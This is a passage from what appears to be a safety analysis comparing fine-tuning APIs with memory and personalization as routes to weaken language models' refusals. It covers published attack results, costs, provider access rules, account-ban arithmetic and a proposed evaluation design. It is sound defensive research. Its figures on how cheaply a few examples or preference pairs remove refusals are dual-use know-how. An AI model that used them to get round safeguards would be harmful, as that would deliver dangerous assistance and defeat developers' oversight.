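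The nearest direct measurement comes from role-play. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned 95 models, each to play a particular character, and tested them on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The training improved role-playing, as intended, and the drop in refusals was a side effect.

Training a model on one fictional character resembles training a per-user adapter, because each resulting model specializes in one personality. A user's email drafts might still teach a model very different habits. The amount of refusal behavior lost also depended on the character's traits. If the same is true of users, a developer that tests only the average adapter could miss the ones that refuse least.

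Guo and colleagues used AdvBench for one of their simulated users, Audrey. Memories from A-Mem raised the harmful-answer rate from 1.4% to 5.8%, an increase of 4.4 points. Role-play training raised the share of requests not refused by about 24 points. Both rates started near zero and neither experiment involved an attacker, so this is some evidence that training can weaken refusals more than memory does. The evidence isn't strong, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and the experiments used different models.

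*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways for reward models to learn individual preferences and found declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. The abstract calls this safety misalignment, but the figure also covers reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the loss of safety. It also applies to the reward model, which scores answers, rather than to the model that writes them.

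The preferences in these experiments were fairly ordinary. One dataset covered things like an answer's style and level of expertise, and another covered summaries of Reddit posts, so the experiments don't show what a user could do by deliberately rating refusals badly. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a newer kind of personal reward model, mentions shared safety constraints only as a possible direction. A developer adopting a design like this would have to add and test those constraints itself.

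### Feedback into the shared model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether a user with no special access could change a shared model through upvotes and downvotes. They simulated the feedback and trained two open models of about seven billion parameters, reporting results mainly for one, Zephyr-7B-beta. Their targets were claims about invented creatures, false financial news and insecure code. None of these targets involves refusing a harmful request, so the study doesn't measure how much refusal behavior feedback can remove.

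The study does show that feedback can change more than a model's tone. In multiple-choice tests, the model's preference for false claims about invented creatures rose from 5% to as much as 65%, and its preference for false financial news rose from 34% to 80.7%. On open questions, the model produced the insecure code in 60% of its answers, but with the same amount of training it went back to its original answers on the invented creatures and the financial news. Even in an experiment where half of a much larger training set was malicious, only 16% of open answers contained the planted content.

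Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model can already do than override what it knows. Removing refusals could involve either. A model that refuses a request may well be able to answer it, so complying may be an existing behavior that feedback could strengthen. But if the model always refuses, users never receive a compliant answer to reward.

Pooling malicious examples with many ordinary ones does not guarantee that they will have little influence. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data, and even when ordinary examples outnumbered them by a hundred to one, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests. However, ten thousand ordinary examples are still far fewer than a large commercial service could collect, and a developer might discard suspicious feedback before training.

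The researchers checked for side effects with a short test of general knowledge, which would not reveal weaker refusals. The model's score barely changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful example led to misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Feedback that teaches a model to write insecure code could conceivably have similar wider effects. Testing the model on a few hundred harmful requests before and after training would help to settle whether it does.

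### Why the published rates don't give a ranking

GPT-4o is the only model with published results for both main routes. Its harmful-answer rate was 57% in Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment and at most 29.3% with the memories in PS-Bench. The two experiments differ in several ways that affect the result, so these rates don't establish that fine-tuning is about twice as effective.

The difference in intent probably matters most, because Kazdan and colleagues were trying to remove refusals, whereas the people in PS-Bench had only talked about their lives. It is fairer to compare ordinary memory with ordinary fine-tuning, such as the role-play training that raised the share of requests the model did not refuse by about 24 points. That is close to DeepSeek-V3.2's increase of 22 points on PS-Bench and far above GPT-4o-mini's smallest increase. The two routes cannot be compared for deliberate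 attacks, because no experiment discussed here gave someone time and a budget to weaken a model's refusals through its memory feature.

The systems tested also differ. Kazdan and colleagues attacked commercial fine-tuning services, while Guo and colleagues connected research memory systems to their five models and did not test the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those products may omit important details when summarizing, not store some information or filter the final answer, which could make them safer than the laboratory versions. They could also be less safe, for example if they supply a detailed profile and many more than three memories.

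The two studies also used different kinds of requests. PS-Bench's examples include asking how to cheat on taxes and how to get somebody fired, and none of its eight categories is devoted to weapons or hacking. The 2023 fine-tuning study tested requests for bomb-making instructions and malware. A model that becomes more lenient about minor wrongdoing when it knows the user's circumstances may remain just as strict about explosives, so a regulator can't learn much from PS-Bench about the most dangerous requests.

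Evidence is mixed on whether newer models are less affected by personal information. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The more capable the model, the less the persona affected how often it wrongly refused a harmless task. This gives some reason to expect current models to be steadier than older ones when they receive personal information, although the failure that matters here is the opposite one, complying with harmful requests. In PS-Bench, memory affected DeepSeek-V3.2 far more than the older GPT-4o-mini.

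### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would test both routes on the same version of the same model, with the same requests and the same amount of effort. The developer is best placed to run it, since it can add a memory feature to the model, fine-tune a copy, and keep the results private. An outside assessor could also run it with the developer's permission. Researchers without that access could test an open model, but they couldn't measure the effects of commercial screening and filters.

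The first stage should involve no attacker. The conversations in PS-Bench's ten histories could be put into a memory system and also used to train ten per-user adapters. If the adapters weakened refusals more than the memories did, the content of the conversations could not explain the difference. This stage would also supply the missing test of per-user adapters. A fine-tuning arm could use a typical customer's harmless dataset.

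In the second stage, testers would deliberately try to weaken refusals. Each would get a fixed budget, say 20 hours and $200, for one route. The budget would limit time and money rather than the number of examples, because a stored note and a training example take different amounts of each to produce. Testers vary in skill, so the organizers should randomly assign several to each route. They should report the typical result as well as the best one, and count the attempts that the service blocked.

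The testers should not see the final requests while they work. If they try 30 versions and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be partly luck, so the chosen version should be tested on new requests. These should cover several levels of severity, with results reported separately for each. They should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a change that makes a model refuse everything would look like an improvement.

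The comparison needs several controls. The analyst subtracts the unmodified model's rate from the rate for each route. Irrelevant notes of similar length show whether the content of a memory matters or only the presence of extra text. Another control is to paste the same notes into an ordinary message. For fine-tuning, a copy trained on unrelated harmless data separates the effect of the chosen examples from the effect of training itself.

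The experiment needs enough requests to tell a real difference from chance. For two independent groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the approximate number in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harmful-answer rates. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60 requests per group, while a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680. Sending the same requests under both conditions usually reduces these numbers. Fine-tuning can also make safety results less consistent, as the title of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* indicates, so the analyst should repeat both the training and the tests instead of relying on one run.

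Finally, the experiment should record whether the model answers, whether the answer would be useful and whether the output filter stops it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses against harmful fine-tuning, measures both harmful responses and performance on ordinary tasks. Measuring both would be useful here too, because a retrained model may stop refusing but also get worse at everything it is asked to do. Judges should score the answers without knowing which route produced them, first with the output filter off and then with it on.

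## How much data each route needs and what it costs

In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples removed most of its refusals and cost about $0.20. No published experiment shows how many chats, ratings or notes would have the same effect through a personalization pipeline. That number would matter less than who writes the answers the model learns from.

### Who writes the answers

A fine-tuning customer writes both the prompt and the target answer. For each demonstration, training reduces

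loss = −log P(target answer | prompt)

The loss is largest when the model assigns the target answer a very low probability. Training therefore pushes the model hardest toward answers it would not have given by itself, even if it has never produced such an answer before.

A personalization user usually supplies messages, ratings or choices between drafts, and the model writes the answers. This user can reward compliance only after the model has complied. If the model complies with a fraction p of requests, collecting k complying answers takes on average

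requests needed = k / p

If each answer has a 1% chance of complying, a user needs about 1,000 requests to get ten complying answers. If the service shows two drafts per request and asks which is better, the user needs about 500 requests to get ten pairs in which exactly one draft complies. A fine-tuning customer can write ten complying answers themselves.

By the formula, feedback takes fewer requests when the model is more lenient. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the PS-Bench requests without memory, so collecting ten harmful answers would take about 70 requests. But most of those answers would be on subjects where the model is already lenient, and the user would already have them. Rewarding them is worthwhile only if the training also affects requests that the model still refuses. More ratings of the same kind don't solve this problem, so control over the answers matters more than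 the number of ratings.

The same limit applies to reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of grading answers and the model writes them. Training can favor a complying answer only if the model produces one, although software sends the repeated prompts.

### When personalization users write them

The difference in control largely disappears when a pipeline learns from text the user has written or corrected. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate adapter for each user. Some users' histories paired inputs with outputs, while others contained only text, such as old tweets, which the adapter learned to predict.

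How much control the user has also depends on how long the outputs are. Tan and colleagues used seven tasks from LaMP, a standard test of personalization, and these five show the range:

| Task | Average records per user | Average output length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the user's product ratings | 960 | 1 |
| Writing titles for the user's papers | 443 | 10 |
| Writing headlines for the user's articles | 270 | 11 |
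| Paraphrasing tweets in the user's style | 121 | 18 |
| Choosing the user's tags for movies | 56 | 2 |

The product-rating task has the most records, but each output is a number from one to five, so 960 of them could not include an example of complying with a harmful request. The 121 tweets are free text, which gives the user far more control. Training on short outputs can still cause accidental damage, because even harmless data can weaken refusals.

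Email is a more realistic case. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) suggests that a model could learn from the messages and emails on a phone to draft replies in the phone owner's style. The training targets would be replies the owner had written.

A developer can learn from corrections without training on the user's words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, had a stronger model rewrite the answer in light of the complaint, and trained on the rewritten version. The user influences the training target but doesn't write it. If the user complained about a justified refusal, a rewriting model with sound safeguards should refuse again, but the paper studied answer quality and did not test this.

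Another design does not train on the individual user's data. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a network, trained in advance and then kept fixed, that reads a user's history or profile and generates a complete adapter in one pass. Some histories might still produce an adapter that weakens refusals, so the developer would have to test the network for that.

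### Formats and minimum sizes

OpenAI accepts demonstrations as a JSONL file, a plain text file with one structured record per line. Each record contains a conversation, including the answer the model should learn, and the file needs at least ten records. OpenAI says it sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If those have no effect, it advises customers to rethink the task before adding more.

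This advice is for teaching a model a useful task. Weakening refusals has taken fewer examples, probably because the model can already answer many of the requests it refuses. Training then has to change only its tendency to refuse, whereas a new task may require the model to learn a format or a set of distinctions.

Preference pairs submitted to OpenAI must be text, and each can cover only one exchange. Fireworks AI, another company that hosts models, requires at least three preference examples. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends at least 1,000 pairs for effective training of its Nova models. Neither figure is an estimate of how many pairs it takes to weaken refusals.

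Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that fine-tuning on ten harmless preference pairs made four OpenAI models answer more than half of a set of harmful requests. Each fine-tuning job cost about $0.10 to $1.70.

The result is relevant to personalization because many personalization methods also learn from preference pairs. It doesn't carry over directly, because a fine-tuning customer supplies both answers in each pair, while a personalization user normally chooses between two answers the model wrote. That restriction offers some protection, but much of it is lost if the developer lets users write or edit one of the answers.

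The two routes can also be combined. Microsoft notes that many customers already have preference data from user logs and A/B tests, in which a business shows different versions to different users. A business that uploads this data to a fine-tuning API trains the model on its users' choices, so those users can influence the model without access to the API.

### How much history personalization uses

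Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for five people, making three passes over each person's history of product reviews. These histories contained between 405 and 987 records. In a separate movie-tagging test, the median history had 36 records.

The longer histories are weak evidence of the minimum amount of data needed. Geyko and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both used the 100 users with the longest histories, who were unusually active. The histories are also used only in the last stage of training. Tan and colleagues first trained the model on each task with thousands of examples from other users.

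A single record can measurably improve a personalized model's accuracy. Sui and colleagues limited the available history on a news-classification task, where a model without personalization was 78.3% accurate. A private adapter reached 79.3% with one record and 80.1% with the full history. Their system, LINEUP, reached 80.6% and 82.2%, so one record produced more than half of its total gain. Much of that gain came from components already trained on other people's data, which the record helped to select. The task involves no refusals, so these results don't establish that a single record could weaken them.

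Systems that put past records into the prompt use very few per request. Tan and colleagues tested one, two and four records, and Geyko and colleagues allowed up to four. The PS-Bench experiments, which did measure harmful answers, retrieved three. To affect a particular answer, a user therefore needs the system to retrieve the right few records, and adding hundreds of unrelated ones would not help.

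### What people reward in real chats

People approve of some answers that a model should not have given, so their feedback is an imperfect measure of good answers. Liu and colleagues studied two large collections of real conversations. People in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly comparing models, while people in WildChat used GPT models for everyday tasks and got free access in exchange for being recorded.

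The researchers searched users' follow-up messages for feedback, such as "great job" or a complaint that the answer was wrong. In the conversations they labeled by hand, more than half of the follow-up messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

The researchers then compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each collection. In both, an automatic scoring tool rated the prompts that led to praise slightly more toxic. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. Many of the low-quality prompts that led to praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts to get around refusals, and the users were encouraging the model to continue.

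This is good evidence that such feedback exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is. The difference in toxicity was slight, and the prompts were selected with an automatic labeler. On the fully hand-labeled conversations, that labeler found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback contained any.

Feedback from ordinary users puts little pressure on a model to refuse less. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, and their share was about the same whether users had praised the response, criticized it or done neither. Most complaints were about unsatisfactory answers. However, these collections contain responses from older models, and users of a stricter model might complain about refusals more.

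Training on the feedback had mixed results. One method encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticized. With feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the open model Vicuna-7B's score stayed at 6.09 on a short set of questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder set. Mistral-7B, also an open model, improved from 3.09 to 3.88 on the short set and hardly changed on the harder one. The training experiments used a sample of 20,000 conversations per setting, far more than the 50 to 100 demonstrations that OpenAI suggests.

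This offers developers little reassurance. Real feedback is noisy partly because people want different things, but someone trying to change a model can give consistent feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al.) showed that consistent simulated votes could plant false claims and insecure code. The chat-log results do suggest, however, that one person's votes among many would have an unpredictable effect.

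### The fee for fine-tuning

Most hosted services charge for training by the token. The price of a job is

price = examples × tokens per example × passes × rate per token

A pass is one complete run through the training file. With 100 examples of 300 tokens each and three passes, the service trains on 90,000 tokens. At $25 per million tokens, that costs $2.25.

OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives that rate for GPT-4.1 and $5 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 mini. Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* listed $5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2025, and Google also multiplies the tokens in the file by the number of passes. Microsoft used to charge by the hour, but in June 2024 *Pricing Update* (AliciaFrame, 2024) announced that Microsoft's Azure service would charge by the token instead.

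| Model and host | Date of the rate | Rate per million tokens | Price of the 90,000-token job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 2026 | $25 | $2.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 2026 | $5 | $0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | June 2025 | $5 | $0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Microsoft | June 2024 | $8 | $0.72 |
| GPT-4, Microsoft | June 2024 | $80 | $7.20 |

The older rates show the range, but these hosts may charge different rates now. The token count for the same text can also differ slightly between models. Microsoft has since introduced a training tier that runs on spare capacity at half its global rates.

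The sample job in OpenAI's guide makes ten passes over the training data, which would raise the GPT-4.1 price from $2.25 to $7.50. Even at the higher price, a refund for a blocked job would hardly matter to the customer.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is more expensive. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices training for o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, at $100 per hour. An hour costs about as much as 44 of the $2.25 jobs.

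Beyond the training fee, OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens to use a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. A thousand requests with 300 tokens in and 500 out would cost $6.90, about three times the training fee in the worked case. Microsoft also charges by the hour for keeping a fine-tuned model deployed, even if nobody uses it.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who pays to fine-tune one of these models shortly before then will have little time to use it.

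### The fee for personalization

A personalization user normally pays nothing for training. For example, Claude's memory is on by default for free accounts, and a paid chat plan costs the same whether or not the user tries to steer the model. The developer pays for the computation, and the cost is tiny for a stored note but can be significant for an adapter.

Measurements by Geyko and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the time and energy needed to train an adapter. On an iPhone 17 Pro, training took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. One user's median example was about 530 tokens long, including the earlier reviews placed in the prompt. If that length was typical, three passes over a 405-record history would total about 644,000 tokens. Training would take 1.8 hours and use nearly half a battery charge, which agrees with the researchers' measurements.

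At $5 per million tokens, the same amount of training through a fine-tuning API would cost about $3.20, so a single round for a million users would cost about $3.2 million. A developer's costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the total is still a reason not to retrain every user's adapter daily. A user trying to steer an adapter might therefore wait days or weeks to see the result of each change.

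### Labor costs more than either fee

If writing and checking a demonstration takes five minutes and the customer's time is worth $30 an hour, a hundred demonstrations take more than eight hours and $250 of labor, compared with a $2.25 training fee. The ratio is the same for a file of any size. Each 300-token example costs 2.25 cents to train on for three passes, so the fee would exceed the labor cost only if the customer spent less than 2.7 seconds on each example.

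The table below applies the same hourly value to both routes. It uses invented times of five minutes per demonstration, two minutes per note or history record, and one minute per chat request.

| What the person prepares | Time | Value of the time | Fee | Wait for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations for fine-tuning | 8 hours 20 minutes | $250 | $2.25 | Minutes to hours |
| 10 demonstrations for fine-tuning | 50 minutes | $25 | $0.23 | Minutes to hours |
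| 5 notes in stored memory | 10 minutes | $5 | None | Until the service uses the notes |
| 36 records for a per-user adapter | 1 hour 12 minutes | $36 | None | Until the service trains the adapter |
| 405 records for a per-user adapter | 13 hours 30 minutes | $405 | None | Until the service trains the adapter |
| Feedback on 10 complying answers, if the model complies 1% of the time | 16 hours 40 minutes | $500 | None | Until a new version of the model |

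Apart from the cost of losing an account, the main expense of a deliberate attempt on either route is the person's time. The one exception is the personalization row with five notes, where a monthly subscription of, say, $20 would cost more than the time spent, though a user whose free account includes memory would not need to subscribe.

Stored memory is by far the cheapest route to try, but its expected benefit is modest. Even the memory system with the largest effect only about doubled GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate on PS-Bench. For a single question, rephrasing might work just as well, although deliberately chosen stored notes might have a larger effect.

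Creating an adapter's history on purpose seems to take a lot of work, but ordinary users build up hundreds of records without any extra effort, and those records may weaken refusals by accident. The labor figures therefore give developers no reason to think accidental damage is unlikely.

First attempts often fail, so the time needed to try again also matters. According to OpenAI's guide, a fine-tuning job may take minutes or hours, and the timestamps on its sample job are about 15 minutes apart. The customer can then test the model, correct the file and run another job. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model from the last three passes through the data, so the customer can compare different amounts of training without paying again. Users who give feedback to a shared model can't retry this quickly.

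The published attack prices of $0.20 and $1.70 cover the training fee but not the time researchers spent choosing an approach, preparing examples and running failed trials. The first person to find a working method therefore pays much more than the published price.

Later users may have much less work to do. Someone who obtains a finished training file only has to pay the fee to submit it, and copying a set of memory notes is just as easy. A history of ratings is harder to reuse because the ratings refer to answers the model gave to one user. Once a working file or set of notes is in circulation, a safety team should therefore not rely on the labor of creating one to protect a fine-tuning API or a memory feature. Higher prices would not help much either, since the 100-example job would cost $22.50 even at ten times the GPT-4.1 rate.

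## Who can use each route: accounts, identity checks and available models

The fee and the labor would stop few people from trying to weaken a model's safeguards, so who can get access matters more. OpenAI will soon block all new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, while anyone with a free Claude account can use memory.

### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. OpenAI gives these dates on its page of planned shutdowns:

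| Date | Who loses the ability to create fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining active customers |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they were built on. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the two GPT-4.1 models, the shutdown date is January 14, 2027, eight days after the last day for new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team, but it doesn't say whether this covers fine-tuned versions.

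OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, though not on the shutdown page. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) and NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* both quote the company as saying that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The quoted passage doesn't mention safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considered fine-tuning too dangerous to offer.

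The rules grant access based on customers' history, which is a poor guide to risk. In the autumn of 2026, a fraudster who had trained a model in 2024 and kept using it could still start a new fine-tuning job, while a hospital that had never fine-tuned a model could not. The rules also make the remaining active accounts more attractive to buy or steal until January.

### What other hosts still train

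Microsoft, Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* covers OpenAI's models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced on November 20, 2026 that fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash was generally available. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several open-weight models that can also be fine-tuned.

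Amazon offers fine-tuning through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describe Bedrock's options. SageMaker added 12 more open-weight models for serverless reinforcement fine-tuning in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

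| Host | Proprietary models a customer can train | Examples of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families; o4-mini and, in private preview, GPT-5, both by reinforcement only | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-32B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Google, November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, GLM 4.7 Flash |
| Amazon, July 2026 | Amazon's Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite; Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss-120b |

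A host may sell access to a model without offering to train it. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced in June 2026 that Bedrock customers could use OpenAI models, but the only OpenAI models on Amazon's training lists are open-weight ones. Microsoft sells recent Claude models but lists no Claude model for fine-tuning. An assessor therefore needs the host's list of trainable models, which is usually much shorter than its catalog.

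Microsoft also treats new and existing customers differently. Under its retirement schedule as of June 2026, existing customers could train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and use the resulting models until October 14, 2027. New customers could train it only until Microsoft retired the original model, which was then planned for October 14, 2026. Existing Microsoft customers could therefore use a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for nine months after OpenAI had shut down its own copies.

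These dates can change. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, said existing customers could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September. By June, the date had moved to April 1, 2027. The post also said new customers could start fine-tuning until March 31, 2026, and invited them to bring training data they had used elsewhere. Anyone who qualified by then would have kept access that later customers could not get.

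### What the hosts require from a customer

Microsoft says fine-tuning requires a project, a suitable role in that project, and an Azure subscription, which is free to create. A user with a basic role can train a model, but only an owner can deploy it. In a large company, this can stop one employee from training and releasing a model alone, but it doesn't stop a customer who created the subscription and owns the project.

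Microsoft also does not ask most customers to apply. Under its access policy, all Azure customers are eligible unless otherwise stated for a particular service. Microsoft requires a registration form only for models it designates as limited access or for customers who want to modify its content filters or abuse monitoring. GPT-5 is an exception in practice because it is in private preview, which is normally open only to customers Microsoft has admitted.

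Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* starts with signing in to a Google Cloud account. The customer then chooses a model, uploads a file and starts the job, with no step for explaining what the model is for. New customers get $300 in free credit, which would cover many small fine-tuning jobs if it can be spent on them.

Posts on Google's forums suggest that access to fine-tuning varies by model. In *Can non-enterprise users still access gemini, nano banana, and veo models*, a solo developer describes fine-tuning Google models from a personal Gmail account and asks whether this will remain possible under the service's new enterprise branding. In *Allowlist request*, another customer asks Google to approve a project for fine-tuning Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the customer could use but not train. Each post describes one person's experience, so neither establishes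 Google's policy.

AWS's lists show which models customers can train and, for Bedrock, in which regions, but they don't include any conditions on who the customer is. A cloud company may still check a payment card, a phone number or a business when someone opens an account. An assessor should open a new account with each host, record every check, and note any that are specific to fine-tuning.

These checks protect proprietary models better than open-weight ones. If a host rejects a customer, they can still download Llama 3.3 70B and train it elsewhere, but they can't download Gemini 3.8 Flash.

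### Access to personalization

Stored memory is tied to an account, so users normally have to sign in to use it. Memory is on by default in Claude, including on free accounts, and so is Gemini's use of past chats. The default matters most for accidental weakening of safeguards, because it determines how many people have memory without having chosen it, whereas someone who wants to misuse memory will turn it on anyway.

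Sign-up checks can differ by country and change quickly, so an assessor should test them directly. The assessor can open a free account in each important market, note whether the service asks for a phone number, an age or an identity document, and see whether memory works before the checks are complete. They can also try to open a second account with the same phone number. A similar test with a paid account would show whether a payment card adds anything to the identity checks.

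An age check should not count as an identity check. It may show that a user is an adult without showing who they are, so an adult banned for misuse could pass it again on a new account.

Access is harder to assess when another business builds the personalized assistant on a model developer's API. That business decides who may sign up, and the developer may know the users only by the labels the business sends. OpenAI calls these labels safety identifiers, and in June 2026 it added a dashboard that groups blocked requests by identifier. If the business assigns a new identifier to each account, the developer can't tell from the identifiers that two accounts belong to the same person.

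The developer could require the business to base the identifier on something harder to replace, such as a verified phone number. The developer would not need to receive the number itself, as long as the business always converts the same number into the same identifier.

### Which models each route reaches

The GPT-4.1 models, whose identifiers date from April 2025, are the newest that OpenAI offers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on demonstrations. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a May 2026 discussion on the company's forum, one customer complained that only GPT-4.1 models were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no new models to the service before it closes.

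A consumer assistant's memory feature, by contrast, works with whatever model the assistant currently runs, so the user gets each upgrade without repeating any preparation. In August 2026, OpenAI updated an API model called chat-latest to match the latest model available to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers. By then OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol for business use of its API, and it now lists GPT-6 models on its shutdown page as the recommended replacements for many older ones.

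The gap in ability is probably large. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the previous family, Luna was the efficient model for high-volume work, so OpenAI apparently expects its efficient line to do what the two older models did.

Assessors can also put sample memory notes in a prompt to the chat-latest model and measure its refusals. This tests the model that ChatGPT subscribers use, without waiting for ChatGPT to write the notes. The test would miss any filters that exist only in the ChatGPT product, and every result needs a date because OpenAI regularly replaces the underlying model.

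The difference in models affects how much a successful attempt is worth. What matters is how much the user gains beyond what is already freely available:

gain = rise in harmful-answer rate × share of those answers that give the user something new

A route with a quarter of the effect on refusals can be equally dangerous if the model behind it is four times as likely to provide something the user could not have found elsewhere. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises an older model's harmful-answer rate by 60 percentage points, and 5% of the extra answers contain something new, so the user gains something new from 3% of requests. Memory raises a newer model's rate by only 15 points, but 20% of the extra answers contain something new, which also comes to 3% of requests.

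How much risk a newer model adds depends on the request. An old model can already help someone cheat on taxes, so a better one adds little. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software is much harder, and a model that can't do it poses no danger there, even if it never refuses. For the most serious requests, an assessor should therefore test whether the model can do the task as well as whether it will agree to.

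Newer models may also have stronger safeguards, as Astra did compared with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's cyber tests. A user who reaches a better model through memory may therefore find the same notes less effective.

The gap between a company's newest models and those customers can fine-tune varies by host. Google's customers can fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is far more recent than GPT-4.1, though Google's release notes already cover a Gemini 4 model. A fine-tuning customer therefore gives up much less ability at Google than at OpenAI. The gap is wide for Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock, where the only Claude model customers can fine-tune is Claude 3 Haiku, whose identifier dates from March 2024. Claude's memory feature, by contrast, runs on Anthropic's current models.

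Microsoft's preview of GPT-5 training narrows the gap for customers admitted to it, but it allows only reinforcement fine-tuning, which can't reward a compliant answer that GPT-5 never gives. Supervised training of Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't have this limit.

### What an identity check accomplishes

An identity check can deter people who don't want their name attached to an attempt. It also makes a banned account harder to replace and can help the developer recognize someone who comes back. How much this matters depends on how often attempts fail and how often the developer notices them.

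Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. If the attempts are independent and the user can always open another account, the average number of accounts needed for one success is

accounts = 1 + b(1 − s) / s

With a 10% chance of success (s = 0.1) and a 50% chance of a ban after each failure (b = 0.5), the user needs 5.5 accounts on average. These add $5.50 to the cost of the attempt if each account takes a dollar's worth of effort, but $275 if each requires a borrowed or stolen identity worth $50, which is far more than the training fee for a small job.

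Linking accounts has a stronger effect than making them expensive. If the developer recognizes the user after the first ban and refuses any new account, the user must succeed before that ban. The probability is

P(success before a ban) = s / [s + b(1 − s)]

Suppose each attempt to remove a model's safeguards has a 10% chance of success, and the developer bans a user after noticing a failed attempt. If the developer notices half of failures and an identity check stops banned users from opening new accounts, a persistent user has about an 18% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without the check, a user who keeps opening accounts will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the developer notices only 5% of failures, the chance rises to about 69% even with the check. An identity check is therefore a poor substitute for detection, because the developer can only ban users whose failures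 it notices.

An identity check establishes, at best, who opened the account. It does not reveal what is in a training file or stop a legitimate business from accidentally weakening a model's refusals with harmless data. A dishonest employee at a verified company could misuse its access, and so could someone who stole its API key. Bans also tend to apply only to one company's service, so a person whom Microsoft banned could try Google unless the two shared information.

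Checks are easier to justify for fine-tuning because it has fewer customers. Microsoft reported in a February post that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If each review takes two hours, one person could review 500 customers in about half a year. Reviewing a million users of a memory feature at the same rate would take about a thousand people a year.

A developer could instead check only those users of the memory feature whose behavior raises concern, for example by asking for identification after several blocked requests. Most people could then use memory without handing over documents, but the check would miss anyone who got around the safeguards without triggering a block.

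### Approved ways to get fewer refusals

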